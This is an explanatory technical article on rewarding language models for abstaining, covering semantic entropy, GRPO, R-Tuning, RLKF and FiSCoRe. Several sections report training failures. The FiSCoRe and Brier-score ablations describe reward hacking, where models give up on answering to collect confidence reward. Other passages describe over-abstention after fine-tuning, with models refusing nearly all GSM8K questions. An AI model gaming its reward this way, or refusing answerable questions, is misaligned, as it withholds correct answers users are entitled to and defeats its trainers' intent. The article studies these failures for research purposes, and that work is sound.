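# Abstention in language models trained with consistency-based rewards

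## How disagreement between sampled answers is measured and rewarded

A consistency-based reward is a training signal for a language model that depends on how much several answers to the same question agree in meaning. Developers use such rewards, among other things, to teach models to abstain, which means declining to commit to an answer because of uncertainty. The more familiar method uses an answer key to identify the questions the model gets wrong, but answer keys cost money, and many questions have none. Measuring agreement takes only computing time, because the trainer can ask the model the same question ten times and compare the replies.

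The method relies on a model's tendency to repeat an answer it has learned, in varying words, and to give different answers when it is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though the question is the same. They call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary because they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Checking whether sampled answers agree can expose confabulations, but not a misconception absorbed from the training data, because the model then gives the same wrong answer every time.

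### Measuring the scatter

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most probable token, while at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1 to see how much they vary, plus one at 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and check for correctness.

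Comparing the ten answers word by word would exaggerate how much they disagree. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* that a model that replies "The capital of France is Paris" and then "Paris is France's capital" is not meaningfully uncertain. So the answers have to be grouped by meaning into semantic clusters.

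The usual test of whether two answers mean the same thing is two-way entailment, which requires that each answer must be true whenever the other is. To group answers by meaning, Farquhar and colleagues compare each answer in turn with the first member of every existing cluster. If a judge model classifies the two as entailing each other, the answer joins that cluster. If it matches none, it starts a new one. The judge's input includes the question, because "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." They chose GPT-3.5 as the judge after finding that its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

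Requiring entailment in both directions sometimes makes the test too strict. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two clusters, which made the model look uncertain even though both answers were correct. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, which turns each answer into a vector and groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. This avoids the judge but risks grouping answers that differ in meaning, since two answers that differ by one crucial letter can have very similar vectors.

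Semantic entropy condenses the clusters into one number. If M sampled answers fall into clusters of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, and pᵢ = nᵢ/M is the share of answers in cluster i, then

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. For ten answers:

| Cluster sizes | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 | 0.90 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 10 × 0.230 | 2.30 |

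The middle group's entropy of 0.90 is about what two and a half equally common answers would give (e to the power 0.90 is 2.46). The maximum entropy for M samples is ln M, so four samples can score at most 1.39, and entropies from groups of different sizes are not directly comparable. Farquhar and colleagues also define a version that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. The counting version performed about as well in their tests, and it works on models whose probabilities are hidden.

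Researchers use three measures to judge how well a confidence signal such as low entropy predicts a right answer. To compute expected calibration error, they group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

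Calibration error and AUROC can disagree sharply. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

AUROC suits semantic entropy best because semantic entropy is not a probability. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The models were small and medium-sized ones from 2023. An AUROC of 0.79 is good for a method that uses no labels, but when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one still has lower semantic entropy about one time in five.

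### Turning the measure into a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a procedure assigns the answer a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. The algorithm doesn't give the model a correct answer to copy. It does need a baseline for comparison, because a reward of 0.5 is better than usual on a question where the model usually gets 0 and worse than usual where it usually gets 1.

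Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes that baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the algorithm samples a group of G answers, gives each one a reward rᵢ, and computes its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. DeepSeek used groups of 64 answers, though 8 or 16 is now more common.

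If an answer key shows that the cluster of three is correct in the group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, a correctness reward gives those three answers 1 and the other seven 0. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.53 and each wrong answer −0.65. Training therefore pushes the model towards the correct minority answer.

Without an answer key, a consistency-based reward scores each sampled answer by how many others in the group match it. If six samples give the same wrong answer and no other answer is as common, those six earn the highest reward in the group. Their advantage is positive, so the same algorithm that would be used with a key makes the wrong answer more likely. Rewarding agreement therefore trains the model in the same direction as an answer key when the majority is right, but in the opposite direction when it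 is wrong. The trainer can't tell from the sampled answers alone which case applies.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens with right-or-wrong rewards. A model with success rate p gets all G answers in a group right or all G wrong with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, which is 43% for p = 0.9 and G = 8. They report an overall rate of 44% across about 215,000 maths problems.

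Semantic entropy is a single number for the whole group of sampled answers, so using its negative as the reward for every answer would give each one an advantage of zero. The reward has to differ between answers in the group, as a reward based on cluster size can. But if ten answers fall into ten separate clusters, they all receive the same reward, and the question on which the model is most uncertain produces no update. For the model to learn to abstain on such questions, the reward must also depend on something other than cluster size that varies within the group.

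Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. It enlarges the advantages on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because rewards on those questions hardly vary. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), omitting it also puts less weight on hard questions that the model only occasionally gets right, which may be some of the most useful examples.

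### The KL penalty

A consistency reward alone would not stop a model from giving the same word in reply to every question, since its answers would agree perfectly. To limit such drift, many training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the two models. It is the average, over answers drawn from the model in training, of the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that model now gives the answer to the probability the reference model gives it.

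The penalty is zero when the trained model matches the reference model, and very large when the trained model favours answers to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes it as a guard against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by producing degenerate output.

The divergence penalty is fairly weak. *DeepSeekMath* multiplies the divergence by 0.04. Suppose training raises the probability of a one-word answer from 30% to 90% and shrinks the alternatives in proportion. The divergence is then 0.79 nats and the penalty about 0.03, which is small compared with advantages of around 1. Some later recipes, including those for the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral, have dropped the penalty. Both rely heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer, so their choice may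 not carry over to a reward for agreement, which involves no such check.

### When abstaining pays

"Abstention" has several meanings. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts any refusal to answer, whether because the question has no answer, the model lacks confidence, or a reply would conflict with human values. Consistency-based rewards bear on the lack of confidence. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may be able to give the recipe correctly, and ten samples would probably all be refusals. Abstention in the narrower sense is saying "I don't know", or marking an answer "unsure", because the answer may be wrong. This lowers coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and some of the loss may be over-abstention, which is abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly.

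Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one loses λ, and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

This is above zero exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when p is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Researchers often call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to decide.

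With λ = 0, which is ordinary right-or-wrong marking, the threshold is zero and a guess is never worse than silence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) blames much of the persistence of confident falsehoods on this: of ten widely used benchmarks that its authors examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a threshold t in the question and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is the same rule solved for λ. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 3, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects the slip.)

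Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change when the model should abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the same rule on a smaller scale, with its threshold at τ. The paper also cautions that the incentive does not ensure that the model accurately estimates its own chance of being right, and this applies to every version of the rule.

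A model can also have a usable estimate of that chance and fail to act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty in the prompt and varied it from 0.1 to 100. The models still answered almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 at penalties of 10 and above, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The average would have been −0.09 if the researchers had overruled the model and applied the threshold to its stated confidence. The model's stated confidence therefore contained much of the necessary information but did not determine whether it answered. The models dated from 2025 and newer ones may respond better, but the result helps explain why researchers build the rule into training instead of only stating it in the prompt.

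### Where abstention enters training

The simplest way to use disagreement in training is to let it determine the target text. The trainer picks questions on which the model seems uncertain, replaces their answers in the training data with "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate the result. Tjandra and colleagues choose those questions by their semantic entropy. This method uses no reward, and the trainer decides which questions deserve an abstention before training starts.

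A model can also abstain by answering every question and marking the answers it doubts as "unsure" and the rest as "sure". The reward depends on whether the flag is appropriate, which can be judged by whether the answer belongs to a large cluster. Because the reader still sees the answer, wrongly marking it "unsure" does less harm than wrongly withholding it. A numerical confidence works similarly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, recommend training the model to report one with every answer and letting whoever deploys it choose the threshold.

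"I don't know" can also be treated as one more possible answer, with its reward compared with those of the other answers. In *TIAR* (2026), a group contains some right answers, some wrong ones and some abstentions, worth +1, −1 and 0, so the threshold is 50%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is instead 3, and the earlier group of ten contains three right answers, six wrong ones and one "I don't know", the rewards add up to 3 − 18 + 0 = −15 and their mean is −1.5. Before any division by the standard deviation, each right answer has an advantage of +2.5, the abstention +1.5 and each wrong answer −1.5.

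One training step therefore makes both the right answer and "I don't know" more likely. This is the intended result, because only a third of the attempts succeeded, which is below the 75% threshold. With no penalty for errors, the reward for the same abstention would be 0.3 below the mean, and training would make it less likely.

The training step does not match the rule exactly. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) note in *Honesty Is a Race* that dividing by the standard deviation shifts the threshold, and they leave the division out of their own runs. Competition for reward also differs from training on a fixed target text because each step changes what the next group will contain. As abstentions become more common, fewer sampled answers remain that could provide a training signal when the model is right.

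## Teaching refusal with semantic entropy labels

Before researchers rewarded agreement directly, they used disagreement among sampled answers to choose fixed target texts. Their results show how well this disagreement signal works without the complications of reinforcement learning.

### From an answer key to sampled answers

The approach began with a method that required correct answers to the training questions. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then fine-tuned the model (continued its training on a small set of example texts) on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

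R-Tuning-U, a variant of R-Tuning, sorts the questions without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times at temperature 0.7, and the half of the questions with the highest entropy over the answers get the label "I am unsure". The answers in the target texts still come from the key, so only the sorting avoids using it. The researchers scored both versions by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. R-Tuning-U beat the version that sorts with the key in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, but in only two of six on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

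R-Tuning-U compares answers by their exact wording. That is fine for a single word or a multiple-choice letter, but ten differently worded sentences that name the same city get the maximum entropy of 2.30. Tjandra and colleagues use semantic clusters instead. They prepare each training question in four steps:

1. The model answers once at temperature 0.1. This is its standard answer.
2. The model answers ten more times at temperature 1.
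3. A judge model groups the ten answers by meaning, and the trainer computes their semantic entropy.
4. If the entropy is above a threshold τ, the target text is "I don't know the answer." Otherwise the target is the model's own standard answer.

Fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce these targets. Because the targets don't use the answer key, the model can learn when to abstain but learns no new facts.

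The researchers tried nine thresholds between 0.25 and 2.25. The lowest threshold produces an abstention whenever any of the ten answers disagree, since even a nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.33. The highest produces one only when all ten answers differ, since a single matching pair lowers the entropy to 2.16. The group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, whose entropy is 0.90, becomes an abstention at the three lowest thresholds and keeps its standard answer at the other six.

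Of the nine thresholds, the researchers chose the one that scored best on 500 validation questions. Scoring these questions requires an answer key, so the method needs some correct answers, though far fewer than R-Tuning does.

### Scoring a model that may decline

Accuracy on the questions a model chooses to answer is a poor way to score this kind of training, because a model can keep it high by answering almost nothing. Tjandra and colleagues propose the accuracy-engagement distance (AED) instead. If a model answers C of D questions correctly and I incorrectly, then

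AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

This is the distance between the model's results and those of an ideal model that answers every question correctly, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Lower is better. (One sentence in the paper has it backwards and puts the maximum at the point where every answer is right.)

Their example compares two models on 2,500 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 70% right, so C is 1,750, I is 750 and the AED is 0.30. The second answers only ten and gets seven right. Its accuracy on answered questions is also 70%, but its AED is 0.71.

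A model that never answers also scores 0.71, whatever the questions. A model that always answers scores 1 minus its accuracy, so it gets the same score when it is right 29% of the time.

The AED also contains an implicit penalty for errors. Answering one more question lowers the distance when the chance of being right is above I/(I + D − C), which is Chow's rule with an error penalty of λ = I/(D − C). For a model that answers everything, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The penalty shrinks as the model abstains more. With 1,500 right answers, 400 wrong ones and 600 abstentions, λ is 0.4 and the threshold is 29%. The AED therefore suits a user who doesn't mind some guessing, but a user who wants answers only at 90% confidence would need a different score.

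### What the labels achieved

Tjandra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine), Natural Questions (queries typed into Google) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here asked without the passages). Each set supplied 2,000 training questions. They ran every experiment once with answers of a few words and once with full-sentence answers. They tested each trained model on the kind of questions it had trained on (in distribution) and on sets it had not seen (out of distribution).

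They also compared DeBERTa, a fairly small model trained to recognise entailment, with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge. For a fair comparison, they rebuilt R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U with the same two kinds of target text, so the methods differ mainly in how they sort the questions. The table gives the average AED.

| Answers and test questions | Untrained model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa | Semantic entropy, Llama-70B |
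|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in distribution | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Short, in distribution | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Sentences, out of distribution | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| Short, out of distribution | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.473 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 30.1%, measures AED, which also counts unanswered questions, although the paper describes it as a cut in hallucination rates. The comparison is with R-Tuning-U on sentence-length answers, where R-Tuning-U did far worse than the untrained model. On sentence-length BioASQ answers, R-Tuning-U had an AED of 0.654, not far from the 0.71 of a model that answers nothing. Compared with the untrained model, semantic entropy with the larger judge lowered average AED by about 4% on sentences and 8 to 10% on short answers.

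Training slightly worsened some results on questions the model already handled well. The untrained model did best on TriviaQA, with an AED of 0.192 for sentences, while models trained with the larger judge on any one of the other three sets scored between 0.210 and 0.223 there.

Semantic entropy's in-distribution scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked τ on the same validation questions they report, while R-Tuning has no threshold to tune. The out-of-distribution scores don't have that problem, and semantic entropy with the larger judge still beat R-Tuning there, even though it sorts questions without an answer key and R-Tuning uses one. A likely reason is that R-Tuning classifies each question by a single answer, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Ten samples would usually show that it was a guess. With one model and 2,000 training questions per set, this is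 weak evidence that disagreement is the better signal in general.

### How much depends on the judge

The choice of judge made almost no difference on short answers. On sentence-length answers, the average AED after training was worse than the untrained model's with DeBERTa and better with Llama-70B, both in and out of distribution. The gap between judges was widest for a model trained on three question sets together, which scored 0.421 in distribution with DeBERTa and 0.319 with Llama-70B.

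*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a judge can split equivalent answers or merge different ones. In Tjandra and colleagues' method, a wrong split teaches the model to refuse a question it can answer, and a wrong merge can turn a guess into a training target.

Audits on short answers give some idea of how often this happens. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a DeBERTa judge clustered answers with 94% accuracy. Most of its errors split differently worded refusals into separate clusters. That mistake does little harm here, because a model that refuses in ten different ways gets a refusal as its target whether or not those refusals are clustered together.

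*Anchor and Check* (2026) reports less encouraging results on short answers from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Switching from exact matching to a small entailment judge lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points, and 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. Plain text comparison may therefore be good enough for answers of a few words, but sentences need a judge, preferably a strong one.

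### RLKF: from labels to preferences

Training a model to imitate fixed labels can make it refuse far too often when the questions change. An and Xu (2025) report in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on science exam questions fell from 65.3% to 9.2% after it was trained this way on ParaRel. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on arithmetic questions with a mixture of answers and refusals as targets. The model improved at arithmetic but refused nearly all of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

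Their alternative, published some months before Tjandra and colleagues' paper, is Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF). It replaces the target text with a preference for one reply to a question over another. For questions without an answer key, the trainer samples N answers and counts how many give the most common one. Any answer ranks above a refusal if that count is more than half of N, and below a refusal if it is less than half.

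In the group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the preferred response would therefore be an answer. That answer is picked at random from the samples, so it could come from one of the smaller clusters. This means the pair trains the model only on whether to answer, not on which answer is right.

For arithmetic the researchers had a key, and the rule there is finer:

- If every sample is right, a right answer ranks above a refusal.
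- If some are right, a right answer ranks above a wrong one.
- If none is right, a refusal ranks above a wrong answer.

The preferences then train a reward model, a second language model that gives each reply a single score r. Its training minimises

−ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the other. Finally, the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), from which DeepSeek's researchers derived GRPO, trains the answering model to earn high scores, with a KL penalty.

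Unlike a consistency-based reward, RLKF measures agreement only once, on the original model, to build the preference pairs. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each reply separately, so the model gets no extra reward for repeating the same answer across replies.

Without a system prompt, the original model answered 73.8% of GSM8K questions wrong and 24.6% right. After RLKF, for which the researchers used no GSM8K answer key, wrong answers fell to 40.4% and right answers to 17.0%. Most users would probably accept losing about 8 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 33 wrong ones.

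Agreement deserves only part of the credit. Xu and colleagues also tested how often the reward model picked the better reply in GSM8K pairs built with the correct answers, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Reward model's training data | Better reply chosen |
|---|---|
| General helpfulness preferences | 51.6% |
| The same plus agreement pairs from GSM8K | 53.4% |
| The same plus keyed pairs from arithmetic | 57.9% |
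| All three | 67.1% |

Agreement pairs alone barely helped the reward model. It preferred refusal more often on questions beyond the answering model's knowledge (56.3%, up from 27.3%), but on questions within that knowledge, its share of correct choices fell from 95.0% to 42.9%. The researchers attribute this to noise in the agreement pairs. Adding the same noisy pairs to arithmetic pairs labeled with an answer key produced a nine-point gain, so agreement worked better here as a supplement to a key than as a replacement for one.

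The simplest way to use agreement is to sample several answers to each question and refuse if they disagree. This also scored somewhat higher than RLKF on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy and truthfulness, 44.6 against 41.5 on GSM8K, but it used ten times as much computation per question. The advantage of training is that the model can decline after a single attempt.

### Errors that repeat

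Sorting questions by agreement assumes that the model knows an answer if it repeats it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where this assumption fails. They sampled 15 answers at temperature 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched it in meaning. For four models on two question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from errors that were not self-consistent with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, near or below the 0.5 expected by chance.

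That failure follows almost directly from the definition, because if every wrong answer in the test has near-zero entropy, right answers can hardly have less. The trend with model size is more informative. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or increased slightly. These models are from 2024 and later ones may differ, but if the pattern holds, semantic entropy will fail to detect a growing share of models' mistakes as the models improve.

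Self-consistent errors are also fairly specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model could therefore catch many mistakes that drawing more samples from the first would miss.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, so the model's answers were nearly as consistent when wrong as when right.

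The size of the blind spot varies between models. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA for Llama-3.2-3B but 0.75 for Gemma-3-4B. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of exactly zero, so a stricter threshold can't separate them. On BioASQ, entropy could bring Ministral-8B's error rate down to 15% only if the model declined nearly every question. Adding a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations helped, but training it requires known correct answers.

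The clearest evidence on what this does to abstention training comes from an August 2026 experiment. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi measured confidence using token probabilities instead of disagreement between samples. The model answers each question once, and its confidence is the average log-probability it gave to the answer's tokens. The rest of the method resembles that of Tjandra and colleagues. The questions the model answered least confidently get the target "I'm not sure", and the others keep the model's own answer.

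The researchers compared this with a version that chose the abstentions using a key, at roughly equal coverage, and found no statistically detectable difference for any of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, got 44.5% of its answers wrong before training, 14.9% after training with a key and 16.4% after training with its own confidence. Coverage was low, however. The confidence-trained Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of the 700 test questions, and Qwen3-1.7B answered only 8%, or about 56. With so few answers to compare, a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

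Asaria and colleagues say the main limit is confidently wrong answers. They report that 39% of all questions received wrong answers, most of which the signal did not flag (36% of all questions). These figures must come from a looser threshold than the comparison above, where wrong answers made up at most about 7% of all questions. Tightening the threshold evidently removes many confident errors but greatly reduces coverage. This works with token probabilities because they still vary among confident answers, whereas semantic entropy is zero for every unanimous group.

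Both methods use the model's confident errors as training targets. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, its entropy is zero and fine-tuning teaches it to give that date again. The original R-Tuning-U avoided this because its target texts contained the correct answer even where the model seemed sure. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, since rewarding agreement can strengthen a wrong answer that only a majority of the samples share.

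## Rewarding "sure" and "unsure" by cluster size

FiSCoRe (Fine-grained Semantic Confidence Reward), a 2025 method by An and Xu, rewards the model for marking each answer "sure" or "unsure" according to how many other samples agree with it. A lone answer marked "unsure" earns the same confidence reward as a majority answer marked "sure", so a reward based on agreement doesn't have to favour the majority answer.

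The flag also lets the model learn from questions on which all ten sampled answers differ, which it could not do with a reward for cluster size alone. If six of the ten answers are flagged "unsure" and four "sure", FiSCoRe rewards the six.

### How the reward works

The prompt tells the model to answer as briefly as possible between one pair of tags and to write "sure" or "unsure" between another. It includes three "sure" examples and three "unsure" ones. The user then discards the answers marked "unsure", so the model gives an answer even when it abstains.

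In training, the model gives ten answers to each question at temperature 1, and an entailment model sorts them into semantic clusters. The confidence reward is 1 if the answer belongs to a cluster of at least five and says "sure", or belongs to a smaller cluster and says "unsure". Otherwise it is 0. An and Xu add a reward for using the tags properly and a correctness reward for matching the answer key in meaning:

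r = 1 × r_confidence + 2 × r_format + 4 × r_correct

FiSCoRe therefore needs an answer key, and correctness carries the largest weight. Agreement affects only the flag.

This example uses the group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1. It assumes that all ten answers use the tags properly and have the flags shown in the table. The advantages depend on which cluster is right.

| Cluster and flag | Answers | Reward if the six are right | Advantage | Reward if the three are right | Advantage |
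|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, "sure" | 4 | 7 | +0.96 | 3 | −0.48 |
| 6, "unsure" | 2 | 6 | +0.46 | 2 | −1.02 |
| 3, "sure" | 1 | 2 | −1.57 | 6 | +1.12 |
| 3, "unsure" | 2 | 3 | −1.06 | 7 | +1.66 |
| 1, "unsure" | 1 | 3 | −1.06 | 3 | −0.48 |

In both cases, the right answer becomes more likely, whether it is flagged "sure" or "unsure", and the wrong answers become less likely. This fixes the main defect of rewarding agreement directly, which would have made the six wrong answers in the second case more likely.

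The flag reward does not depend on the answer key, though. When the three matching answers are right, they earn more for "unsure" than for "sure", while the six wrong answers earn more for "sure". This is defensible if the flag is meant to describe the model's present state. If training makes the right answer more common, its cluster will eventually reach five and "sure" will earn the higher reward. But if all ten samples are wrong, the correctness reward is zero for each of them, and the flag reward is the only training signal. If one wrong answer appears eight times, the model then learns to be sure of it. When the samples split evenly between two answers, "sure" earns the higher reward for both, although the answers contradict each other.

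An and Xu would have left this group out of FiSCoRe's training data, at least at the start, because its semantic entropy is 0.90 and they removed every question below 1. With ten samples, that cutoff excludes every question on which seven or more answers agree, since even clusters of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of only 0.94. They say that easy questions bias the flag reward, so that the model abstains too rarely, and produce little difference in reward within a group.

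On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy and reliability both improved as An and Xu sampled more answers per question, and levelled off at about ten. This makes sense, since cluster size in a small sample is a noisy estimate of how often the model would repeat an answer.

### Earning the confidence reward without knowledge

Without the correctness term, a model can earn the full confidence reward even if all its answers are wrong. It can give ten different wrong answers and mark them all "unsure", or give the same wrong answer ten times and mark it "sure" each time. The second case resembles the constant answers that models can learn under majority voting. In both cases, all ten rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal.

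An and Xu ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, setting the correctness weight to zero and keeping the confidence weight at 1. On TriviaQA, the model abstained on almost every question. It scored high on abstaining and close to zero on answering. They call this reward hacking because the model collected reward for low-confidence wrong answers. The flags were accurate in a narrow sense, since "unsure" is the right label for an answer that the model hardly ever repeats. But the flag was meant to separate good answers from bad ones, and it can't do that if the model stops producing good ones.

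An and Xu don't say why the model became unsure of everything rather than sure of everything, but the reward suggests an explanation. Suppose the model marks all ten answers in the group of 6, 3 and 1 "unsure". Only the four minority answers then earn the reward, so the update makes the common answer rarer and the answers scatter further. If it marks all ten "sure", only the six earn the reward, and agreement grows. Each tendency reinforces itself, so the starting point matters. Because of the entropy filter, no training question begins with more than six answers in agreement, and on many of them no cluster reaches five. "Unsure" therefore usually earns more reward from the first step. A training set full of easy questions might well have made the model sure of everything instead.

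Restoring the correctness reward largely fixed the problem. Reliability and the score for answering rose steadily with its weight, and weights above 1 worked better than 1. An and Xu, who chose a weight of 4, think higher weights help because a correctness reward is harder to earn than a confidence reward and so needs more weight.

A gap remains on questions where the model never samples the right answer. The correctness term gives no signal on these questions, and repeating one wrong answer with "sure" earns as much as giving scattered answers with "unsure". On other questions, repeating the best guess with "sure" earns the full confidence reward and the best available chance of the correctness reward. The reward therefore never requires a fully trained model to say "unsure". An and Xu report no collapse into always saying "sure", but they trained for a single pass through the data, and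 longer training would be a harder test.

The same failure appears when models state a numerical confidence, which suggests it has little to do with clusters. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to give an answer with a confidence c between 0 and 1. One version used only the Brier score as its reward, −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. It answered 0.03% of the easy questions in BigMath, a maths dataset, correctly, compared with 95.4% for a model trained on correctness alone. Models trained on rewards of this type sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

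If a model is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence, its expected Brier reward is −p(1 − p). This is zero when p is either 0 or 1, so an answer that is certain to be wrong gets the same reward as one that is certain to be right, and is far easier to produce. Adding 1 for a right answer changes the expected reward to p², which rises with p, so greater accuracy always increases the expected reward.

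A correctness reward can also be too small. If the trainer doubles the Brier penalty and leaves the correctness reward at 1, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then earns more by giving up than by trying on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues tested this version on reading questions from which they had removed some of the source texts. Accuracy was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after training on correctness alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the maths set DeepMath but hardly changed on BigMath. A bad incentive evidently doesn't always lower accuracy, so one successful run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

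FiSCoRe's confidence reward has a maximum of 1 whether the model is certain or not, so in principle even a small correctness weight should make right answers the better choice. An and Xu still needed a large weight, which suggests that the difficulty lay in learning, because the model can improve its flag faster than its answers when right answers are rare in the samples.

### Scoring answers and abstentions together

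An and Xu score the trained models with measures that depend on what the model knew beforehand. A question is "known" if the original model could answer it. Each test question then falls into one of five cells:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Unknown | | N₄ | N₅ |

An answer marked "unsure" counts as an abstention. The empty cell means that the scheme has no separate category for questions the model learned to answer during training.

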